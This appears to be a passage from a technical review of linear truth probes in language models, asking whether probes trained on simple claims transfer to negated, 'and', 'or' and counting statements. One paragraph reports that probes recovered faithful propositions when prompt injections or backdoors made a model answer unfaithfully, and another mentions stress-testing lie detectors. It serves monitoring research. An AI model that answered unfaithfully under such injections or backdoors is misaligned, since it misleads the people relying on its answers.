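Bao and colleagues tested transfer more directly, building on the same datasets. They trained four types of probe on affirmative and negated atomic statements from all six topics, then tested them on compounds made from affirmative statements about the same facts. Two of the probes, logistic regression and the mass-mean probe, also appear in the earlier studies. The third was a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between true and false statements. The fourth was a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that can learn curved boundaries.

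They also edited the "or" sentences so that both halves were complete. In the sentence about Malacca, "it is in Vietnam" became "the city of Malacca is in Vietnam". This makes the "or" sentences more like the "and" sentences, and each half more like the statements the probes were trained on. The change should help a probe that evaluates the whole sentence, but also one that only picks up the two halves.

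In Llama-3.1-8B, all four probes scored above chance on both "and" and "or" statements for every topic. They did noticeably better on "and" for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words, which Bao and colleagues take as a sign that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret. The probes also transferred to both types of compound in Mistral-7B. Across the Llama models, the probes tended to do better on compounds when the model was more capable.

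The agreement between probe types makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one training method. The perceptron could have learned to combine two truth signals, but its training data contained only single claims, so it had no examples from which to learn "and" or "or". Whatever allowed it to classify compounds was probably already in the model's activations. The control with random weights supports this, since no probe got far above chance even on single claims when the model was untrained.

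However, a probe could score well above their AUROC threshold of 0.5 using one part alone, and simply adding the parts' truth values could rank every compound correctly. Even a perfect AUROC on these tests therefore could not show that the model had combined the parts. The results are still good evidence that truth-related information from single claims carries over to compounds.

The improvement with model ability is also ambiguous. A more capable model might be better at working out the truth of the whole statement, or it might just as well have stronger and cleaner signals for each part, which would also improve a sum of those signals.

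Bao and colleagues' work on negation supports the one-direction view more clearly. They trained probes on affirmative statements alone and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Success again meant an AUROC above 0.5. If the two-direction model is right, a mass-mean probe passes this threshold when $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. More capable models therefore seem to rely more on the general direction and less on the polarity-sensitive one.

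Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negation came from the language models, not the probes. This also limits how universal the truth direction can be. In Llama-2-7B, true and false statements separated clearly in the middle layers only for Spanish vocabulary. Even Llama-3.1-8B, their main model for compound statements, has no single direction that works across negation on every topic.

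Probes trained on the atomic statements also transferred to question answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. On a set of trivia questions, about 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64% of those that one of the probes labelled true. A direction that reflected only the wording of simple statements would be unlikely to help with either task, so these results make a general truth signal more plausible, but they do not show how the model handles connectives.

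### One direction across different kinds of fact

Vicidomini's July 2026 study tests how well a single truth direction works in 14 newer, mostly very small models from six families, all with fewer than four billion parameters. The method takes pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest. It needs no training, and labels only determine which end of the direction means "true".

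When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main direction of the differences had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general direction. This result, obtained without labels for which statements were negated, independently supports Bürger and colleagues' second direction. It also shows that the general direction is not the most prominent one in a model this small.

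A single direction also worked less well as the facts became more varied. The table compares its AUROC in Qwen2.5-1.5B with that of a logistic regression probe that could use the whole activation.

| Statements | Single direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from a mix of CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

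On the mixed set the single direction loses about 0.20, compared with 0.05 on the common facts. Vicidomini attributes the larger loss to the truth direction varying between kinds of material. This is a difficulty for the one-direction view even for statements without "and" or "or". A defender could reply that the models are small and that Marks and Tegmark, like Bao and colleagues, saw more general truth signals in larger ones.

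Vicidomini also found that, at the layer where the single direction worked best, attention's output separated true from false statements better than the feed-forward network's output in all 14 models. Attention moves information between tokens by taking weighted sums, while the feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, using non-linear steps like the ReLU that turns a sum into an "and". If compounds followed the same pattern, the truth signal at the final full stop could be largely a sum of what attention had carried there from the two halves. The pattern would suggest this but not prove it, because attention's weights depend on the text and an earlier feed-forward layer could already have combined the parts.

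The study contains no compound statements and uses only facts that a model can retrieve from memory. Vicidomini asks whether the same geometry extends to truths that a model has to compute, and proposes a test with arithmetic pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4". The preregistered prediction is that the truth direction for arithmetic will partly align with the directions for retrieved facts, but less closely than those directions align with each other. A model would also have to compute the truth of an "and" or "or" sentence, even when it has memorised both halves.

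## The view that each part keeps its own truth value and the whole is composed from them

On this view, when a language model reads "Paris is in France and Osaka is in Norway", its activations represent the first half as true, the second as false, and the whole sentence as false. The value for the whole depends on the values for the halves in the way that "and" requires. Li and colleagues defend this view with their linear compositionality hypothesis. They start from the proposition, which linguists standardly treat as what has truth conditions, and argue that models can use representations of propositions compositionally.

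Their evidence is that they could decode the truth of each part of an "and" sentence independently of the whole, and that intervening on a part affected the whole. Decoding tests what information the activations contain, while intervening tests how the model uses it. A plain sum of signals for the parts could explain much of both results.

### Decoding one part at a time

The word "independently" matters because in an ordinary set of "and" sentences, the truth of a part is closely linked to the truth of the whole. With Marks and Tegmark's proportions, a probe that read only the truth of the whole would still label the first part correctly 79% of the time, because it would be right on every true sentence and every false sentence whose first part is false.

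Testing only on false sentences removes that link but creates another, because if the first part of a false "and" sentence is true, the second must be false. By this report's calculation, a probe could read the second part, reverse its truth value, and get the first part right in about 83% of the false sentences. A cleaner test would keep the second part false in every sentence and measure whether the probe can tell true first parts from false ones. For "or" sentences, the second part would need to be true in every sentence.

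The probe's position also matters. At the end of the first half, the model has not yet seen the second, so it has read only an atomic statement with a few extra words in front. Every view predicts that the statement's truth is readable there. Finding the first part's truth at the final full stop would be more informative, because the model would have to carry that information forward and keep it alongside the second part's truth. Even then, the result would count only against a model that discards the parts' truth values once it has worked out the whole, since the additive reading and the compositional view both need readable parts.

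Related evidence comes from facts that a model reads in a text rather than remembers. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used short passages giving the name, country, occupation and favourite food of two people. They trained one probe per category on activations from layer 20 of 40 in Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions. The occupation probe, for example, detects whether a token's activation represents "nurse", "physicist" or no occupation.

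Those probes can find "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist" without showing who does which job. Feng and colleagues therefore looked for a binding subspace, a set of directions along which words that belong together have similar activations. They then assigned each occupation, country and food to the name with the most similar activation. The probes were built from simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. On these, the overlap between decoded and correct propositions was within 10% of what prompting the model achieved. When prompt injections or backdoors led the model to answer unfaithfully, the decoded propositions were closer to the text than its answers.

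So a model can hold several propositions at once without blending them. But the researchers' own lookup procedure assembles the propositions, the passages only list facts, and the probes recover what a text asserts, whether or not it is true. These results support the first half of the compositional view, that parts stay separate, but leave open how a model combines them.

### What composition adds to an activation

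Two parts have four combinations of true and false, so for each connective there are four average activations at the final full stop. As before, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be +1 for a true part and −1 for a false one. The following formula fits any four averages exactly:

$$h(x_1,x_2) = m + x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + x_1x_2\,w.$$

Here $m$ is the mean, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vectors for the two parts, and $w$ is the interaction vector. If $h_{TF}$ is the average when only the first part is true, and so on, then

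$$w = \tfrac14\,(h_{TT} - h_{TF} - h_{FT} + h_{FF}).$$

If the model only adds up signals for the parts, $w$ is zero. Suppose instead that it computes the truth of the whole and stores it with strength $g$ along a direction $t$. The identities for "and" and "or" from the previous section show what this contributes:

$$\text{and: } \tfrac{g}{2}(-1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2)\,t, \qquad \text{or: } \tfrac{g}{2}(1 + x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)\,t.$$

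The terms for the parts are the same for "and" and "or", but the interaction vector is $+\tfrac{g}{2}t$ for "and" and $-\tfrac{g}{2}t$ for "or". The table gives the scores along $t$ that this report derives for each hypothesis when every signal has strength 1.

| Parts | Sum only, either word | Whole only, "and" | Whole only, "or" | Parts and whole, "and" | Parts and whole, "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
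| both true | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| only first true | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| only second true | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| neither true | −2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| interaction | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The compositional view predicts the last two columns if each part has its own signal along $t$. If those signals lie in other directions, a probe along $t$ would give the "whole only" scores, and probes along those other directions would read the parts' truth values.

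The change of sign between "and" and "or" is stronger evidence than the interaction itself. Models rescale their activations between layers, so a second true part might raise the score by less than the first did. That would produce an interaction even in a model that did not use the connective, but the interaction would have the same sign for "and" and "or". Subtracting one interaction from the other on matched sentences would largely cancel such effects.

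The size of the interaction is also informative. Divided by the contribution of a single part, it is 0 for a pure sum, 1 for a pure reading of the whole, and one third in the last two columns (ignoring signs). Marks and Tegmark's 1,500 "and" sentences would be enough to measure it. If scores within each combination have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the interaction would be about $0.03\sigma$, even though only about 129 of the sentences have no true part.

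### How far addition can go

In a much earlier study, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) tried to build "and" and "or" out of addition alone. They trained a small recurrent network on a communication game, without any language data. An encoder received a scene of up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and compressed the targets into a message of 64 numbers. A decoder had to identify the targets using the message and the scene.

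To work out what a message meant, Andreas and Klein gave it to the decoder with many other scenes and noted which objects it picked out. They could then match messages to human descriptions with the same meaning. For messages $f$ and $f'$ and a third message $f''$ that meant "both $f$ and $f'$", they looked for a single matrix $M$ such that

$$Mf + Mf' \approx f''.$$

They fitted another matrix for "or", and a simpler operator, $Nf$, for "not". The table shows how often the decoder's reading of the constructed message was logically correct.

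| Operation | Single objects | Whole scenes | All sampled scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| and | 90% | 56% | 37% |
| or | 92% | 54% | 19% |

The 90% for "and" is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that accepted only exact copies of the original targets already agreed on 81% of objects. For "or", the same rule agreed on 58%.

The formula has no interaction term, yet it gets most individual objects right. The decoder is a non-linear network, so it can apply a threshold to a sum and recover something close to "and" or "or". Andreas and Klein conclude that the two operations are not well approximated as linear everywhere. A missing interaction term would produce this poor fit, but so could other causes. The encoder produced all three messages from separate sets of targets and never combined two of them, so the experiment shows a regularity among the messages,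 not a step in the network's computation.

### Negation already needs a product

There is better evidence that language models compute an interaction in the case of "not", and it comes from the two-direction model of Bürger and colleagues. Let $u$ be +1 if the claim inside a statement is true once "not" is removed, and −1 if it is false. The polarity $p$ is −1 for a negated statement, so the truth of the whole statement is $\tau = up$. Since $p^2 = 1$, it follows that $\tau p = u$, and their equation becomes

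$$\hat a = \mu + u\,p\,t_G + u\,t_P.$$

This rewriting is the report's own, but it doesn't change the model. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ represents whether the inner claim is true, and the general direction $t_G$ represents whether the whole statement is true. "The city of Paris is not in France" shifts the activation by $+t_P$ because its inner claim is true, and by $-t_G$ because the whole statement is false.

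This is the structure the compositional view proposes, in which the truth of the part and the truth of the whole can both be read. The truth of the whole is the product of $u$ and $p$, a pure interaction that no sum of the two can equal. Since $t_G$ separates true from false negated statements on topics that were not in the training data, models that have this direction must combine the inner claim with the "not".

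The same reading could also explain the differences between models. $t_P$ is prominent in Vicidomini's small Qwen model, which suggests a strong signal for the inner claim and a weak one for the negated whole. Transfer to negated statements is better in more capable Llama models, which would follow if those models computed the product more reliably. The inner signal need not be truth itself, since Marks and Tegmark's "close association" would fit the equation equally well.

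Negation is an easier case than "and", however, because one of its two inputs, the negating word, is already in the sentence. For an "and" sentence, the model has to retrieve two facts from memory and carry information about the first across the sentence to combine it with the second.

### Interactions with no apparent use

An interaction term is not strong evidence of composition, because models also produce one when they don't need it. In the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to show that models would not represent the XOR of two unrelated features, but found that they did. In ±1 coding, XOR is $-x_1x_2$, so a readable XOR is equivalent to a non-zero interaction vector.

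Marks took statements about cities and their negations, put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and trained probes on Llama-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. One probe had to detect whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both (the XOR of the two). A model has no obvious reason to compute this, but the probe was almost perfect, as were the probes for the other XORs that Marks tried. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%, the accuracy a probe would get by detecting "at least one of the two".

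Replies to the post reported weaker effects in other models. One commenter combined the "Alice" feature with the sentiment of Amazon reviews and got above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. Another looked at Pythia-70m, a tiny model, and found results above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

Interference is one possible cause. If the same attention heads carry two features to the final token, they must divide their attention between the two, so each feature arrives in a slightly different form when the other is present. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a probe can find even a small systematic difference. Models may also compute many such combinations early on because some will turn out to be useful, as XOR with "not" clearly is.

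Either cause makes decoding harder to interpret. Once a probe can decode two parts and their XOR, it can decode every logical function of the two, including those that don't match the sentence's connective. A useful control would be to train two probes on "or" sentences, one to detect "both parts are true" and the other "at least one part is true", and compare the strength of the two signals. If the model composes the whole from its parts, the "at least one" signal should be stronger.

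Useful combinations seem to be represented more strongly than accidental ones. In Marks's PCA plots, "not" lay along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. A truth probe that Marks trained only on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but one trained on affirmative statements transferred poorly to negated ones. The XOR of truth and speaker is apparently too weak to disrupt a probe's transfer, whereas the XOR of truth and negation is strong, as expected if it is the truth of the inner claim, which the model needs.

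*Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests why a probe might not use the weaker combinations. The paper studies a toy network that computes the "and" of many pairs of inputs, and compares the weights needed to read one input with those needed to read the XOR of two. The XOR weight vector is about 2.4 times as long, by this report's arithmetic. Standard training penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either signal would tend to use the single input.

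### Whether the general truth direction is one feature

If models produce so many combinations, the general truth direction $t_G$ might itself be a linear combination or a logical function of other features. Bürger and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change in the data. But they point out that the direction works on a wide range of material, including statements that end with an exclamation mark, although all the training statements ended with a full stop. A blend of narrow features would probably have failed somewhere in that range.

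The rewritten equation suggests that a feature can be both elementary and composed. For negated statements, $t_G$ carries a product, but it may also be a feature in its own right that later layers use. One reply to Marks's post makes the same point about the paired questions used in CCS. The truth of each version is the XOR of the answer shown and the correct answer, but the model may still represent truth as a basic feature because it is so useful for prediction.

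If $t_G$ were a blend of a feature for correct associations and a feature for the truth of a complete assertion, a probe along $t_G$ would mix the two features' responses to a compound. The association feature would respond to each half of an "and" sentence, and the assertion feature would respond to the whole. The probe's scores would then look like the last two columns of the table above, although neither feature alone would produce such scores.

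### Interactions that a model uses, and ones it does not

The strength of an interaction is only indirect evidence that the model uses it. A direct test is to remove the interaction and see what changes. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a different kind of problem. Its prompts state that a conference runs from, say, January 13 to March 13, and that this is as long as the time from May 13 to a date the model must complete. The answer depends on all three months named, and the prompt never states the gap between the first two.

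They ran every combination of months through Llama-3.1-8B and split the activations at the last token into a mean, a term for each month, a term for each pair and a term for all three. This extends the formula for $h(x_1,x_2)$ above to three inputs with twelve values each, and is also exact. In the middle layers, the interaction between the first two months was arranged by the gap between them. The three-way interaction became arranged by the answer at about layers 17 and 18.

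Removing the first of these interactions did the most damage at layers 15 to 17. After layer 17, removing the three-way interaction did the most damage, and a model that kept only the mean and the three-way interaction did better than the unmodified model. Arora and colleagues could also change the answer predictably by replacing an interaction with the one for a different gap. The interaction between the first two times in a problem about hours also worked as a replacement in the problem about months.

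The other two pairs of months also had neatly arranged interactions, but removing those made almost no difference. Control prompts suggested that such patterns can arise just because two related words appear in the same text. This is the clearest reason not to infer composition from geometry, since an orderly $w$ for "and" sentences could also make almost no difference when removed.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer to the month problem emerged about five layers after layer 12, where Bao and colleagues probed their compound statements. Their probe could therefore be reading the truth values of the parts before the model has combined them, although truth values may combine earlier than months do.

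The removal test needs care with "and" and "or", because neither depends entirely on the interaction. If a model stores the truth of an "and" sentence with strength 1, subtracting the interaction changes the scores from 1, −1, −1, −1 to 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −1.5, by this report's calculation. Every sign is still correct, so the model's answers might not change. "Exactly one of the following is true" statements would suit the test better, since their truth depends only on the interaction.

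### Intervening on the parts

This bears on the second result of Li and colleagues, that intervening on one part affects the truth of the whole. A sum also predicts such an effect, so the two views differ only in whether the effect depends on the other part. The table shows what should happen when an intervention changes the first part from false to true.

| Second part | "And" sentence | "Or" sentence |
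|---|---|---|
| true | false becomes true | stays true |
| false | stays false | false becomes true |

If the model only adds, the intervention raises the raw score by the same amount in all four cases. If it composes, the score should rise in two cases and barely move in the other two, and which two rise should depend on the connective. This comparison also needs raw scores or log-odds, not just true/false answers.

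Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues come close to this design in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (November 2026), a study of negation. They gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. They propose that a model works out whether the two sentences describe the same event ($m = 1$ if they do, $m = 0$ if not) and whether their polarities agree ($\rho = p_1p_2$, with each polarity coded +1 or −1). The product $m\rho$ gives the answer, with +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for undetermined.

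To test this, Doan and colleagues ran pairs of prompts through Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, two open models that had passed their behavioural tests. For each variable, they learned a 64-dimensional subspace of the activation, copied only that component from one prompt into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Copying relative polarity $\rho$ at the last token of the claim changed the answer as predicted in more than 99% of cases in both models. Copying the polarity of a single sentence did so in 68% to 88% of cases.

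At the token just before the answer, relative polarity still worked more than 99% of the time, but single polarities had fallen to between 13% and 15% in Qwen3-8B and to 42% and 52% in Phi-4 Mini. The parts were easiest to identify near where the model read them, and their combination lasted longer. If truth values behave the same way, each part might keep its own truth value, as the compositional view claims, only in the middle of the computation.

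The most relevant experiment changed two variables at once in prompts about different events, where the correct answer is "undetermined". The researchers took the value for "same event" from one source prompt and the relative polarity from another. The second source prompt's answer was also "undetermined", so the researchers couldn't just be copying an answer across. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer after both changes.

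| Model and intended answer | Better single swap | Both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini, false | 0.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-4 Mini, true | 12.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, false | 0.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, true | 2.8% | 98.5% |

Neither swap has much effect alone, but the two together usually work. This is good evidence that the two variables act jointly on the answer, though two signals whose sum has to cross a threshold would produce a similar table. Doan and colleagues accept that their result doesn't establish that the model literally multiplies the variables.

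Another of their tests exposed a weakness in the learned subspace. They copied relative polarity from prompts about different events into prompts about the same event. When the two prompts had the same relative polarity, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. The subspace therefore doesn't hold one value with a fixed meaning in every context. When the events match, it is also indistinguishable from a general signal for "the answer is true". An experiment on compounds would have the same problem, because the truth of the whole sentence nearly always matches the answer the model is about to give.

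One way to distinguish them is to ask about something else, such as whether the first half is true, while the model still has the whole sentence in its context. Another is to state the truth values in the prompt, so that a failure to combine them can't come from a forgotten fact. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that state that A is true and B is false, define C by a formula such as "not A or not B", and then ask for C. The researchers replace activations in the facts, the formula or the question separately, and measure how far each replacement moves the model towards the correct answer. The same interventions on city statements would then show how much of the difficulty comes from recall.

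## The view that probes for truth transfer only narrowly

A probe trained on true and false statements finds a feature that differs between the two groups, but that feature may not be truth. Sceptics argue that it is often something narrower that matches truth in the training sentences but not in others. This concern began when Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes failed on negated statements. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), they also argued that existing probes are unlikely to measure what a model believes.

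Probes for truth have transferred better to compound statements than to negated ones, at least when the compounds are joined by "and". But "and" statements are a poor test for detecting a probe that follows a feature other than truth.

### Features that match truth only in the training data

Truth coincides with other features on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", such as the close association between a city and its country. It also coincides with popular belief, since almost everyone with an opinion about where Paris is gets it right. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes and treats the choice of training data as the main difference between them, because it determines how well a probe can separate the intended concept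 from others that vary with it.

A small calculation of this report's own shows why compounds may not expose the problem. Suppose a probe's score is a blend of truth, with weight $\alpha$, and association, with weight $1-\alpha$. On a single affirmative claim both features equal +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, so the score is the same for every $\alpha$. More training data of this kind can't determine the blend. On a compound, let the truth feature respond to the whole sentence while the associations of the two halves add up:

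| Parts | "And" | "Or" | "Exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both true | $2-\alpha$ | $2-\alpha$ | $2-3\alpha$ |
| one true | $-\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| neither true | $\alpha-2$ | $\alpha-2$ | $\alpha-2$ |

For "and" and for "or", the probe scores every true sentence above every false one for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Even at $\alpha = 0$, where the probe doesn't respond to truth at all, its AUROC is perfect. Only "exactly one" can reveal this, because the probe ranks those sentences correctly if $\alpha$ is above one half and incorrectly if it is below. So a sceptic can accept nearly all the successful transfers to "and" and still claim that the probe learned something other than truth.

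### An unsupervised probe on harder compounds

City statements are easy, and popular belief about them is correct. TruthfulQA is designed to separate popular belief from truth, with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. In an informal experiment published on a forum, one researcher joined pairs of TruthfulQA answers with "and" or "or" and tested whether contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels, worked as well on the compounds as on the simple answers.

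The researcher tested Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Each prompt gave a few worked examples, then a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and ended with "True" or "False". The two endings provided the contrast pairs that CCS needs. The researcher used 1,634 simple items, 1,564 with "and" and 1,591 with "or", each set split about evenly between correct and incorrect answers. The probes were trained on a middle layer (the 40th of 80 in Llama 2), and there were about 500 evaluations. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of CCS probes trained only on simple answers, probes with random weights, and logistic regression trained with labels on the same kind of item as the test. The table omits the spread of the logistic regression figures because they varied by at most 0.4 points.

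| Model | Test items | CCS trained on simple answers | Random probe | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | simple | 75.9 ± 6.0 | 60.2 ± 6.0 | 97.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | "and" | 74.8 ± 5.5 | 58.4 ± 5.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | "or" | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 56.4 ± 4.4 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | simple | 75.9 ± 2.6 | 65.4 ± 4.8 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | "and" | 75.0 ± 3.1 | 57.3 ± 5.0 | 97.2 |
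| Llama 3 70B | "or" | 61.0 ± 2.7 | 55.1 ± 5.3 | 96.9 |

A random direction should average 50% on balanced data, but the random probes scored 55% to 65%, so the evaluation probably kept whichever labelling of the two sides was more accurate, as Burns and colleagues did. An accuracy of 61% on "or" is therefore only about six points better than a random probe's.

According to the experiment's summary, probes trained on simple sentences in Llama 2 are unlikely to transfer to compound ones. This doesn't fit well with the table, where scores fall by 1.1 points from simple answers to "and", far less than the variation between runs. The drop on "or" is real, but it isn't clearly a failure of transfer, because CCS probes trained on "or" items in Llama 2 reached only 61.5% on "or" items, slightly less than the probes trained without any.

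Transfer in the other direction looks worse, but the Llama 2 probes trained on "and" had learned very little that could transfer. They scored only 61.7% on "and" itself and 60.5% on simple answers, the same as random probes. In Llama 3, probes scored 74% to 76% on simple answers, 75% to 76% on "and" and 58% to 61% on "or", whether they were trained on simple answers, "and", "or" or all three. Their accuracy depended almost entirely on the test set, whereas it should depend on the match between training and test sets if probes learn features specific to one type of sentence.

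The sceptics' best evidence in this experiment is the limited overlap in which questions the probes got right, counting a question as right only if a probe classified every sample of it correctly. Of the questions that probes trained on simple statements got right, "and"-trained probes also got 36% right in Llama 2 and 78% in Llama 3, while "or"-trained probes got 32% and 51%. Two probes with similar accuracy can be right about different questions, as one would expect if each had detected a different feature. These shares are rough, though, because they varied by 27 to 43 percentage points between runs.

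The last column of the table suggests that CCS is the weak part. A linear probe trained with labels separated true from false compounds almost perfectly in both models, including "or" compounds, so the activations held information that CCS missed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who had hoped to use CCS for alignment, came to think that it finds the most prominent feature rather than knowledge. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky et al. (2023) had already investigated why CCS does poorly on autoregressive models, which, like both Llamas, predict text one token at a time. They had also applied Burns and colleagues' idea about "and", using conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

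The experiment does not include the obvious comparison of logistic regression trained on simple answers and tested on compounds. The 97% figures come from probes trained separately on each type of item, so they would be just as high if "and" and "or" each had its own truth direction.

### From one fact to counting

Poulis and colleagues ran labelled probes across types of statement, on facts the model certainly has. They built a ladder of six tasks from the same knowledge of where cities are, so missing facts can't explain a failure higher up the ladder. The table also gives the share of activation variance that lies along each task's own truth direction, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

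| Task | Example | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| one fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| one negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| two facts with "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| counting over two cities | exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France | 3.3% |
| counting over five cities | exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
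| two counts over six cities | exactly 2 of six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | 1.1% |

Truth is thus at least as prominent in the "and" sentences as in the single claims, but then almost disappears. Probes trained and tested on the same task show a similar drop. They were nearly perfect on the first four tasks from the early or middle layers onwards, but on the five-city task their AUROC peaked at only about 0.8, in the late layers.

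Transfer weakens at about the same point. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negated facts and on "and" sentences. Transfer among these three tasks was strong under every prompt in all four models tested, which came from the Llama and Gemma families. It dropped sharply on the longer counting tasks. The paper's main text excludes the two-city lists from this drop, but its appendix includes them. Training on harder data didn't help. A probe trained on two-city counts scored 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task.

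Sceptics of broad transfer also have to explain why probes trained on equations with a single operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks, which included "and" sentences. The equations contain no cities, countries or conjunctions, so what the probes learned was not specific to geography. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly unless the prompt asked the model to judge correctness, in which case their mean AUROC was also 0.96.

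Transfer also depends on the layer and the prompt. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe that was almost perfect on affirmative facts had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7, Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and their general direction about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction explained the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing rather than a permanent feature of the model. Testing on an "and" of two affirmative claims would not have revealed the early-layer error, because association and truth agree on both halves.

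The study also compared bare statements with statements that follow the question "Is the following correct?" and precede the word "Answer". For the three simplest tasks, the truth directions in the two settings were almost at right angles. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions. Leaving out "Answer" brought the direction most of the way back to that of the bare statement, so the question alone doesn't explain the change. Replacing the question with random words also changed the direction, though less. The probe may partly pick up the coming answer when the model is about to reply. Because the prompt affects the direction, the TruthfulQA experiment, which asked for a verdict every time, is hard to compare directly with studies that present bare compounds.

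### Why two parts may be the easy case

Poulis and colleagues tested longer lists of cities to find out where the difficulty begins. Performance fell at three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. They attribute the drop to counting. With two cities, a model can check whether both match the stated country, as it would for "and", but with three it has to keep a tally.

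The additive reading suggests a slightly different account, in which a probe that added up signals for the parts would pass and fail in the same places as the actual probes. Replacing a false part with a true one can never make an "and" sentence false. The same goes for inclusive "or", and for "exactly 2" when the list has only two cities. The sum of the signals is therefore highest for the true sentences. But a third French city makes "Exactly 2 of these three cities are in France" false, so the true sentences fall in the middle of the range, with false ones on both sides. The stated number also changes from sentence to sentence.

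The success on "and" and the failure on counting may therefore have the same explanation, which doesn't require the model to have evaluated either kind of sentence. That explanation is incomplete, though, because a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82, which a plain sum should not allow. Some information about whether the tally matches the stated number must be linearly readable, unless the probe used an unrelated cue. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude such cues and that their harder statements are also longer. The sudden drop at three cities is some evidence against length as the cause, because length grows steadily with each added city.

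A sentence such as "Paris, Lyon, Nice, Lille and Marseille are all in France" would distinguish the two accounts, because it requires five facts but no exact count. The probe should fail to transfer here if the number of facts is the problem, but should transfer if the problem is exactness. "At least two of the following" would also be a useful test, since it requires counting but stays true when there are extra matches. The six tasks include neither of these forms, and they don't include "or" statements either.

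### Whether the model or the probe is at fault

Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the language model, because transfer to negated statements improved in more capable models. They add that the type of probe made a negligible difference in those models, so a simple probe is enough to find the truth direction once it exists.

Some studies also train a new probe on the statements where the old one failed, which helps show whether the model or the old probe caused the failure. If the new probe fails too, the information is missing or hard to read linearly, and the model may be the cause. If it succeeds, the information was there and the old probe used the wrong direction.

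| Original training data | Test data | Original probe | Labelled probe trained on the test type |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-city counts | five-city counts | AUROC 0.57 | AUROC 0.82 |
| simple TruthfulQA answers, CCS | "or" answers, Llama 2 70B | 63.8% accuracy | 97.2% accuracy |

In both rows, most of the loss comes from the original probe. The model's limitations can explain at most the gap between 0.82 and 1 in the first row, and very little of the loss in the second. Part of the difference in the second row comes from the switch from CCS to labelled training.

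The choice of layer weakens the reply further. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the polarity-sensitive and general directions are about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version of that model. When the two are balanced, a mass-mean probe's transfer to negated statements should fall to chance. Their success on four of six topics may therefore reflect the choice of layer 12 as much as the model. A few layers later, at least for cities, the same kind of transfer works well. A model that looks weak in their comparison might just develop the general direction at a later layer.

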